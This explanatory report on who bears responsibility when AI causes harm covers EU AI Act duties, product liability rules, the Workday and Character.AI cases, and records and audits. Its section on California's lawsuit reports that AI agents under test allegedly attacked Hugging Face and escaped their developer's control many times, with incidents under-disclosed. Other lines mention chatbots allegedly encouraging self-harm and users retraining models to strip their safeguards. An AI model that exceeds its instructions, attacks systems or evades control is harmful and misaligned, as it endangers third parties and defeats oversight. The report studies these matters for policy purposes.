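The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes such checks easier by allowing deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. Providers of high-risk systems could already do this, and the amendment doesn't require deployers to do it. One condition forbids passing the data to anyone else, so the supermarket cannot send applicants' ethnicity to the software company. It could instead calculate its own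 pass rates and send only the totals, which would reveal a gap across 500 employers without disclosing any applicant's ethnicity.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all of a provider's duties if it does one of three things to a system already on the market.

| What the supermarket does | Result under Article 25 |
|---|---|
| Sets the cut-off at 60, as the instructions allow | Remains a deployer |
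| Puts its own brand on the tool | Becomes the provider, though a contract may share out the work differently |
| Retrains the tool on its own past hiring decisions | Becomes the provider if this is a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or the tool's purpose |
| Has an ordinary chatbot rank CVs | Becomes the provider, because the new purpose makes the system high-risk |

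The rule in the last row could apply to many employers. On a plain reading, if a supermarket manager pastes 300 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten, the supermarket becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need technical documentation, a risk management system and evidence about the training data, none of which it has.

Cobbe and colleagues criticised this feature when the Act was still a draft. They argued that it would hold companies responsible for training and testing they had no part in, while the company that did the training had no duties. They also feared that some companies would pretend to comply, since much of the system relies on self-assessment.

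The final law partly meets this objection. The original provider must cooperate with the new one, and the 2026 amendments specify what it must provide: documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But these duties do not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can easily add that sentence to its terms of use, which few customers read. The exemption is fair to a company that actually prevents such uses, but a sentence in the terms of use should not be enough to qualify for it.

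### The delay to December 2027

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to apply to hiring, credit, policing and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so the laboratory now has duties under the Act for its model, while the software company and the supermarket have almost none for the CV tool.

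The European Union justified the delay mainly by citing a lack of technical standards and national authorities. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and standards are supposed to turn such terms into tests that a company can pass or fail. Without standards, each company would have to guess what the terms mean, and a wrong guess would hurt small firms most. A rule that no authority is ready to enforce also puts the companies that follow it at a disadvantage.

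But the delay leaves applicants without the Act's protection for 16 more months. If the 500 employers in the earlier example recruited once a quarter, about 7,500 fewer women than men would pass the screening in that time. The missing standards justify postponing the software company's duties much more than the supermarket's. Employers don't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is scoring them, so lawmakers could have kept that duty on schedule. The supermarket is still bound by EU rules against discrimination and on personal data.

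The delay also lets more tools qualify for a permanent exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that tools already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A single sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same design. This gives companies a reason to leave old tools unchanged, although that may be hard if a tool runs on another company's model and that company keeps replacing it. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

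### Different tests for intimate images

The same regulation banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and applies a narrower test to deployers than to developers.

A developer breaks the ban by offering a system made to produce such images. It also breaks the ban by offering a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images, and the developer must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such images.

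| Case | Developer | Business using the system |
|---|---|---|
| App built to undress people in photographs | Breaks the ban | Breaks it by using the app for that |
| Image generator that undresses people on simple requests and lacks adequate safeguards | Breaks the ban | An advertising agency that uses it for pictures of shoes does not |
| Well-protected generator whose safeguards an agency deliberately defeats | Complies if it corrects the weakness | Breaks the ban |

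This division makes sense because a developer can block a request for all its customers at once, whereas a deployer such as an advertising agency cannot see whether a filter is missing. Developers have to allow for foreseeable attempts to get past their safeguards. Grok's developer would have had a weak defence under this test, because getting past its safeguards required no technical skill.

The ban still has large gaps. It covers only exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, so many of Grok's pictures of women in bikinis or underwear would have been lawful under it. A man who uses AI at home to undress a colleague in a photograph is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so only other laws can apply to him. A business that knows its customers abuse a tool, but has no such purpose itself, also seems to fall outside the deployer's test. It would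 still have to meet the developer's test if it offered the tool under its own name.

Unlike the rules on hiring tools, the ban has no exemption for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The ban has been in force for three days, and no decisions yet show how much protection regulators consider "adequate".

### Whether developers or deployers should carry more

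In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues for moving legal duties towards developers. The committee says that large technology companies are too free to "pass on liability to those who deploy" their systems. It argues that deployers often have less power and fewer resources and are badly placed to identify risks, so responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm. The committee's summary of its findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that British law applies mainly once an organisation puts AI to use, and that regulators cannot test a system before its release or block the release.

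*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee recommends requiring everyone who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system to take care to prevent harm. How much care they must take would depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. The committee also recommends banning the most dangerous uses and requiring advance approval for other systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It suggests the EU's AI Act as a starting point for defining these duties.

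The best argument for the committee's approach is efficiency. If the laboratory corrects a model that marks down applicants for career breaks, it protects applicants at every employer that uses the model. Otherwise, 500 employers would each have to discover the same flaw, and most never would.

British ministers have preferred to regulate AI at the point of use, through existing regulators that know their sectors. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related point that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, compares AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and concludes that lawmakers should regulate products rather than the models inside them. On this view, rules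 strict enough for hiring, if applied to the model itself, would needlessly burden someone who uses it to plan a dinner.

The comparison with motors works well for deliberate misuse but badly for hidden flaws. A blender manufacturer can test a motor before fitting it and would soon notice if it overheated. A supermarket that deploys an AI model would probably miss a slight bias in it, and could not repair the model even if it noticed.

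*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution to a risk, knowledge of it, control over it and ability to prevent harm. In the CV example, the laboratory would be responsible for the model's association between career breaks and poor performance, the software company for the formula and the supermarket for the cut-off. This division fits the facts best, but it could let each company blame the other two, so the law should name one company that must test the complete system before anyone uses it. The EU gives that job to the software company, which seems right because that company assembles the system and can refuse to sell it.

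Britain is not close to adopting any of this. The committee gave the government two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline.

### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but the state dropped this broad duty before it took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, without that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January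 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's SB 26-189 applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as whether they get a job, a loan or housing. According to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見*, by the Taiwanese news service Sun Media (2026), developers must tell deployers what a tool is for, what its known limitations are, what kinds of data they trained it on and how to use it properly, while deployers must inform people before using the tool and explain unfavourable decisions afterwards.

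Suppose a supermarket in Denver rejects a woman after an AI tool scores her CV 54. Within 30 days, the supermarket must explain the decision and the tool's role in it in plain language. It must also give her a simple way to find out the tool's name, version and developer and the kinds of personal data it used, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. She can have false data corrected and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. These rights help if the tool misread her dates of employment, but much less if it scores women slightly lower, because her own file won't show that bias and SB 26-189 no longer requires anyone to look for it. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and courts would divide responsibility between developer and deployer by fault. The developer could be liable only if the deployer had used the tool as intended.

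Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. Businesses still consider the start too abrupt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. This request is reasonable because companies may see the final rules only shortly before they must follow them. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that the promise is not binding.

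California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's, but their thresholds are very different (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules cover tools that replace or largely replace human judgement, so an employer whose recruiters properly consider every CV alongside its score could fall outside them but inside Colorado's.

South Korea places its duties further up the supply chain. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, treats hiring tools as "high-impact" AI. Companies that develop such AI, or build other firms' AI into products or services they offer, must manage risks, protect users, provide explanations and arrange human supervision. An employer that merely uses a finished hiring tool generally counts as a "user", so these duties don't apply to it. The Korean lawyers' association Minbyun has criticised this because the "users" the law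 protects include hospitals and financial companies, while patients and borrowers get little protection. In the CV example, the Act would not require the supermarket to justify choosing a cut-off of 60. Fines are also low, at no more than 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose any for at least a year.

### Open-weight models

If the software company downloads an open-weight model instead of renting one, the model's developer may never learn that the CV tool exists. The developer cannot monitor the tool or withdraw the model. But the software company can examine and test the model itself, and nobody can change the model without warning. The company can therefore reasonably take full responsibility for the finished tool, as the EU's AI Act requires.

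It may still need information that only the original developer has, such as what was in the training data. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. Free, open-source tools and components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. It is unclear how a developer could make such an agreement with thousands of anonymous downloaders. A licence with good documentation might be enough, but the European Union has not said so in the regulation.

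Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Under European Commission guidance from 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. Under the intimate-image ban, the original developer's responsibility may depend on whether removing the safeguards was a "significant technical modification". Retraining the model probably counts and deleting one line of code probably doesn't, but many cases will lie in between. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in current regulation. Developers cannot take back open models after release, so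 checks beforehand matter more for these models.

### Several deployers in a row

Several organisations' tools may assess the same applicant. Suppose a job website ranks candidates, a recruitment agency screens the CVs of those near the top, and the employer scores video interviews. At each stage, 50 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women pass. Of 1,000 equally qualified men, 125 pass all three stages, compared with 91 of 1,000 equally qualified women.

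Under a traditional American rule of thumb, a selection process is suspect if one group's pass rate is below four-fifths of another's. Here women pass each of the three stages at 90 per cent of the men's rate, which meets that standard, but they pass the whole process at only 73 per cent of the men's rate, which does not. Article 26 gives the website, the agency and the employer duties for their own tools, but it makes none of them responsible for the combined result. The employer is the natural choice for that responsibility, because it makes the final decision and could refuse to work with websites and agencies that won't disclose their pass rates.

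## Who pays when an AI application causes harm

Fines for breaching the EU AI Act go to the state, so a rejected applicant receives nothing from them. To get compensation, the applicant has to win a claim against the company or persuade it to settle. Liability law determines which claims succeed, and it also gives companies that expect to pay for harm a reason to prevent it.

### Fault and defect

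A claimant suing for negligence must prove that the company was at fault, meaning that it took less care than it should have, and that she suffered damage as a result. Under strict product liability, she must instead prove that the product was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage she suffered. The maker can be liable even if it was careful.

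If a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together and she ends up in hospital, a negligence claim requires evidence of what the company did wrong, such as skipping a test that its competitors run. Under strict liability, she can point to the answer itself, because customers don't expect a pharmacy's chatbot to recommend a dangerous combination. In both cases, the company can argue that she was already ill or would have taken the medicines anyway.

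AI makes defects and causation harder to prove. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI failures often stem from design choices, so there may be no broken part to show a court. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) adds that linking one design choice to one harmful output takes expertise, money and, ideally, access to the company's systems. This hurts negligence claims most, because the claimant has to say what the company should have done differently.

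The two rules also differ over harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. If a carefully built chatbot still injures one user in a million, that user bears the cost under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, the company may have to pay instead, and it can spread the cost over all its customers through its prices.

### When prevention pays

An American judge, Learned Hand, put the test for fault into a formula in 1947, in a case about a drifting barge. A precaution is due, he wrote, if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. A company deciding whether to spend the money does a slightly different sum. It takes a precaution costing B if

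B < qL

where L is the harm that the precaution would prevent and q is the chance that the company will have to pay for it. Society gains from the precaution whenever B is less than L, so the company's interest matches society's only when q is close to 1.

With diffuse harm, q can be close to zero. Suppose a flaw in a shopping assistant makes 10 million people pay €5 too much, and a €2 million test would have found it. L is €50 million, so the test would prevent 25 times as much harm as it costs. But the company saves money by running the test only if q is above 2/50, or 4 per cent. If one customer in 200 notices the overcharge, complains and gets a refund, q is 0.5 per cent and the company pays out €250,000, so skipping the test saves it €1.75 million.

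The same €50 million loss would be much riskier for the company if 50 people lost €1 million each, because most of them would hire a lawyer. The formula leaves out bad publicity and lost customers, which can cost more than damages. But customers who never notice an overcharge won't leave because of it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and so makes its manufacturer strictly liable. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, including free ones. Indian consumer law excludes free services, so Kumar and colleagues think it may not cover free AI applications.

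The Directive makes such a claim easier to prove. The pharmacy's customer would first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a screenshot and her hospital records. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the chatbot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

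Once a claimant proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions. The presumption based on safety rules will help claimants less at first, because the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

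Manufacturers can normally escape liability for defects that arise after sale. The Directive removes this defence for software still under the manufacturer's control, including where the manufacturer failed to supply a necessary safety update. This rule suits AI products, which companies often run on their own servers and change every few weeks. A manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers whose models behave unexpectedly may try this "development risk" defence, but it should fail for well-known problems such as invented facts.

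The company that built the chatbot is liable, and so is the AI laboratory if its model made the chatbot defective. The customer can claim the full amount from either, and according to the law firm Reed Smith, companies cannot exclude this liability by contract. The two companies can divide the cost between themselves afterwards, but the laboratory's standard terms may make the smaller company pay. A pharmacy that only uses someone else's chatbot is not liable under the Directive, though the customer could still sue it for negligence or breach of contract. If the pharmacy presents the chatbot under its own brand, it counts as a manufacturer too.

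Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only Hungary had finished and that 13 states, including France, Spain and Poland, had made no significant progress. The Bundestag passed Germany's law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so an Austrian injured by a new AI product on 10 December would probably have to rely on the old law, under which it is disputed whether software is a product.

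The national laws will also differ. Faegre Drinker reports that Finland's draft leaves out the development risk defence. Finland and Sweden both drop the word "excessive" from the condition about difficulty of proof, which should help claimants in those countries.

### The damage left out, and the withdrawn directive

The Directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work.

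| Harm | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot's advice on medicines puts a customer in hospital | Yes |
| A companion chatbot worsens a user's depression | Yes, if doctors recognise the damage to her health |
| An AI agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes a company's customer database | No |
| A shopping assistant overcharges 10 million people by €5 | No |
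| A CV tool rejects an applicant because of her sex | No |

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second, broader law, the AI Liability Directive. According to EUbusiness, it would have applied to claims against anyone whose fault influenced an AI system that caused damage. It would have covered every type of damage that national law recognises, including damage from discrimination. Claimants would have had to prove fault, but with similar rights to evidence and similar presumptions. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

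Members of the European Parliament argued in October over whether to revive the AI liability rules. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "big reluctance" among national governments and said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some of the same issues. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, likewise said the AI Act gave Europe a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who supported revival, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, objected that fines punish companies without compensating victims.

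The Product Liability Directive already makes a developer pay when defective AI injures someone, so the charger is a poor example. Benifei's objection is stronger because it applies to people such as the rejected applicant. EU equality law gives her some help, because once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. But in Galina Meister's case in 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything may count against the employer. A right to evidence would have helped people in her position, but it would have done little for the shoppers, who would still have had to sue over €5.

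### Air Canada and Workday

Two North American cases concern how far a deployer can blame its AI tool and how far a developer can blame its customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a discount after buying his ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. When he asked for the money, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024 (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*) and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

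The ruling treats a chatbot's answers like any other information on a company's website, so the deployer is responsible for them. But a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's developer should share the cost. Few passengers would go to a tribunal for C$812, which suggests that an airline's q is low even when the evidence is clear.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the developer of recruitment software instead of the employers that used it. Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software, and every one rejected him. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of the screening to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally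 allowed other older applicants to join the age claim.

More than 15,000 people have joined the AI hiring case against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of people. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says each customer switches on and configures the features. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

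Hilbert describes the deploying company in this case as having been "held liable", but no court has found anyone liable. So far, the case settles only that a developer can face a discrimination claim even though its customers make the final decision. That could still matter a great deal, because more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software and a single lawsuit might expose a pattern across many employers. Workday's best answer is that so many customers configure the tools differently that the applicants don't share a common case.

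### Chatbots and self-harm

Lawsuits over suicide raise the question of whether a conversation can be a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. Hilbert reports that Judge Anne Conway treated the chatbot as a product and declined, at that stage, to treat its output as speech that the US Constitution might protect. She also kept Google in the case because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the boy's death.

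Other cases are still open. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man on the day he attempted suicide, which he survived. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes claims linking the chatbot to stalking and a murder-suicide. OpenAI says it has worked with clinicians to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards help.

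In the ChatGPT cases, OpenAI both developed the system and offered it to the public, so the parties mainly dispute causation. The claimants have unusually good evidence, because the chat log preserves every message. But the log is not evidence of what the person would have done without the chatbot, and suicide usually has several causes.

A verdict against social media companies may help claimants in AI cases. Kumar and colleagues report that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google liable for building addictive platforms that had harmed a young woman's mental health. The companies planned to appeal. Her lawyers attacked design features such as autoplay and algorithmic recommendations rather than any particular post, an approach that would also suit claims over emotional dependence on a chatbot.

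### California's lawsuit and the "autonomous AI" defence

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents had carried out during testing in July. According to the filing, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days (Xinhua (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

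*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* is less than three weeks old and has not yet resolved any legal question. The case concerns whether a developer is liable for harm that occurs before it releases a model, when there is no deployer to share the blame. Product liability fits poorly because the experimental models were not on the market. California relies instead on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a whole community shares.

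The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI tested the models. California already bans the simplest form of the rogue-AI argument, including the defence Air Canada used. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

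AB 316 leaves other defences open. A company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that someone else was at fault, such as the employee who was supposed to supervise the system. But Blycha and colleagues point out that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact way it happened was. After so many published incidents, a company will find it hard to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to exceed its instructions. Connecticut has a narrower rule. Mills reports that since 1 October, employers there cannot use AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

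### Class actions and fines

In a class action, one lawsuit covers many people with the same complaint. Its effect on diffuse harm depends mostly on who belongs to the class. In an opt-in system, people have to sign up, and hardly anyone will do so for €5. An opt-out system includes everyone who doesn't leave the class. EU countries can choose either system for claims by consumer organisations.

The following table applies invented but plausible probabilities to the shopping assistant. Running the €2 million test would save the company money only if it expected to pay more than €2 million without the test.

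| Route | Assumption | Expected payment | Enough to justify the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual complaints | 1 customer in 200 gets a refund | €250,000 | No |
| Opt-in class action | 3% join; 50% chance of winning | €750,000 | No |
| Opt-out class action | Everyone included; 20% chance that someone sues and wins | €10 million | Yes |
| Fine | €15 million; 10% chance of being caught | €1.5 million | No |

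Even a successful opt-out action may compensate few people. In a British case over train fares, the operator Stagecoach agreed in 2024 to pay up to £25 million, but passengers claimed only about £216,000. If the company keeps the unclaimed money, q falls back to the tiny share of people who apply. A court can avoid this by giving the remainder to a charity or consumer fund, which would not compensate the overcharged customers but would preserve the company's reason to run the test.

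Opponents of opt-out actions object that lawyers and investors may take much of the money, and that a company facing a huge claim may settle even if it did nothing wrong. These risks are serious, but judges can limit them by screening weak cases early and reviewing fees. Without opt-out actions, private claims will rarely deter harms as small as €5.

Public authorities can sue without waiting for victims to come forward. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's risks to users, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls this the first such suit by a state. California is asking for $2,500 per violation, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any resulting profits. The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. For the shopping assistant,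 it would be $2,500 if the court saw one unlawful practice and $25 billion if it counted each customer. Taking away profits is more predictable for an overcharge, since a court can work out the company's gain from its accounts.

Public enforcement is weak because authorities discover so few violations. New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation of its rules on automated hiring tools. When state auditors reviewed 32 companies that the city had checked, they found at least 17 possible breaches where the city had found one. If all 17 were real, an offender had about a 6 per cent chance of being caught, and the fine would have to be 17 times the cost of complying to make compliance worthwhile.

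### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance addresses a different problem, that the company may be too poor to pay. A start-up with €1 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so it has no financial reason to spend €2 million to prevent €50 million of harm, even if victims are certain to sue. An insurer that would have to cover the rest has a reason to demand the test first or charge a higher premium. But insurance does not raise q. If shoppers never claim their €5, the insurer pays nothing either, and the premium won't reflect the harm.

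Insurers are also wary of covering AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Their main worry is that a flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week, whereas a driver's mistake causes one crash. Some specialist insurers do cover AI errors, but a law that made insurance compulsory before there were enough of them could shut smaller companies out of the market.

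Pooling can spread such losses. Hilbert mentions the American nuclear industry, whose operators must contribute to a common fund, as a possible model. Another is the US vaccine injury fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose. About 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury.

A similar fund might suit the families in the chatbot cases, who could receive money without years of argument over causation. But a flat levy wouldn't reward companies for taking care. If every chatbot company paid €0.20 per user, a company with 10 million users would pay €2 million whether or not it tested its product. To reward care, the levy would have to rise with a company's record of harm, and measuring that record would bring back many of the disputes over causation. The Product Liability Directive allows a more limited use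 of funds, to compensate people when the liable company is insolvent or when nobody is liable under the directive.

### Whether liability deters useful products

A company pays for the harm its product causes but receives only part of the benefit. If a medical chatbot prevents 1,000 injuries and causes ten, its developer may face ten lawsuits and earn nothing for the injuries prevented beyond the subscription price. Strict liability could then drive a product off the market even though it makes people safer. Blycha and colleagues warn that holding companies strictly liable for the AI agents they use would discourage them from using agents at all, unless there is a way to manage and insure the risk.

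Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied American medical implants after lawsuits in the early 1990s frightened the chemical companies that supplied materials for them. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although the suppliers made only a small part of the finished product. AI has a similar supply chain, so a laboratory that earns a few cents from a software company's medical tool might refuse to supply it if a single injury could cost the laboratory millions.

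The EU's Product Liability Directive softens the rules for the weakest suppliers. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business, and it lets a small maker of software components agree with its customer that the customer will not seek reimbursement from the maker for compensation it pays. Courts can also consider what safety a patient is entitled to expect from a chatbot, and it would be unreasonable to demand perfection.

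The objection is strongest for products that cause rare but serious injuries, where claimants are likely to sue and damages are high. It is much weaker for harm spread thinly across many people. Liability is not excessive for a company that overcharges its customers by €50 million and expects to pay €250,000.

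## Records, audits and incident reports

A court or regulator can judge a company's use of AI only if it can find out what the system did. The political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge it, and consequences may follow. By this definition, keeping logs is not enough if nobody reads and judges them, and neither is an alarming audit if it leads to no fine, repair or lost customer.

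| Instrument | Who gives the account | Who can judge it | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Developer and deployer | Regulators and courts that ask for it | Orders, fines, damages |
| Impact assessment | Deployer, before use | An authority, sometimes the public | Safeguards, or a decision not to use the system |
| Public register | Developer or public body | Anyone | Questions from journalists and politicians |
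| Independent audit | An auditor whom the company pays | Anyone, if the company publishes it | In New York City, a fine for having no audit but not for a bad result |
| Serious-incident report | Developer | A regulator | Investigation, correction or recall |

### The records behind one rejection

Suppose a woman who has spent six years at home with her children applies to the supermarket chain in March. The CV tool scores her 57, three points below the cut-off, and she gets a rejection email. In September she hears that other parents had the same experience, and she asks the supermarket why it turned her down.

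| Party | Record it probably holds | What is probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Dates on which it changed the model | Any link between its model and her application |
| Software company | Her CV and the score | The model version, instructions and formula in use that day |
| Supermarket chain | The rejection email and today's cut-off | The cut-off in March, and whether a recruiter opened her CV |
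| Applicant | Her CV and the email | The score |

The supermarket could run her CV through the tool again. If it now scores 64, the first score may have been a mistake, the laboratory may have replaced the model since March, or the software company may have rewritten its formula. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, notes that companies often log what goes into and comes out of an AI service but not the model version, prompt, thresholds or configuration behind a particular result. Without those details, nobody can reconstruct how she was rejected, even if everyone cooperates.

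The missing record would need little storage. At a kilobyte per application, the versions, cut-off and recruiter's actions for 300 applications at each of 500 employers would take up about 150 megabytes. Getting three companies to supply their share of the record is harder.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. But the Act doesn't list what a hiring tool's log must contain, and six months is short enough that the supermarket could lawfully delete a log from March in the same month that the applicant complains. Keeping CVs for years would create a privacy risk, so a sensible compromise would be to delete them but keep the history of versions and cut-offs, which contains no personal data.

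The applicant has some power to demand an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer refused a phone contract because of an automated credit check, and others in that position, are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If a company pleads trade secrecy, a court or authority has to weigh that interest against the person's right to an explanation. The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so the supermarket might argue that a recruiter made the decision. That argument would be weak if the recruiter never opened the applicant's CV, but she would need the missing record to prove that.

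### Impact assessments and registers

Deployers write an impact assessment before anyone has been harmed. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a deployer to describe how it will use a high-risk system, whom the system is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The deployer then sends the results to the national authority.

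The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to check creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses the CV tool to screen nurses would need an assessment, but the supermarket would not. Data protection law would usually require the supermarket to assess the risks to applicants' privacy and other rights, but the company could keep that assessment private.

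Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions about people, and must publish the results. Their answers to about 100 questions produce a score, which places the system at one of four levels. The level determines the department's duties, and at the two highest levels a person has to make the final decision.

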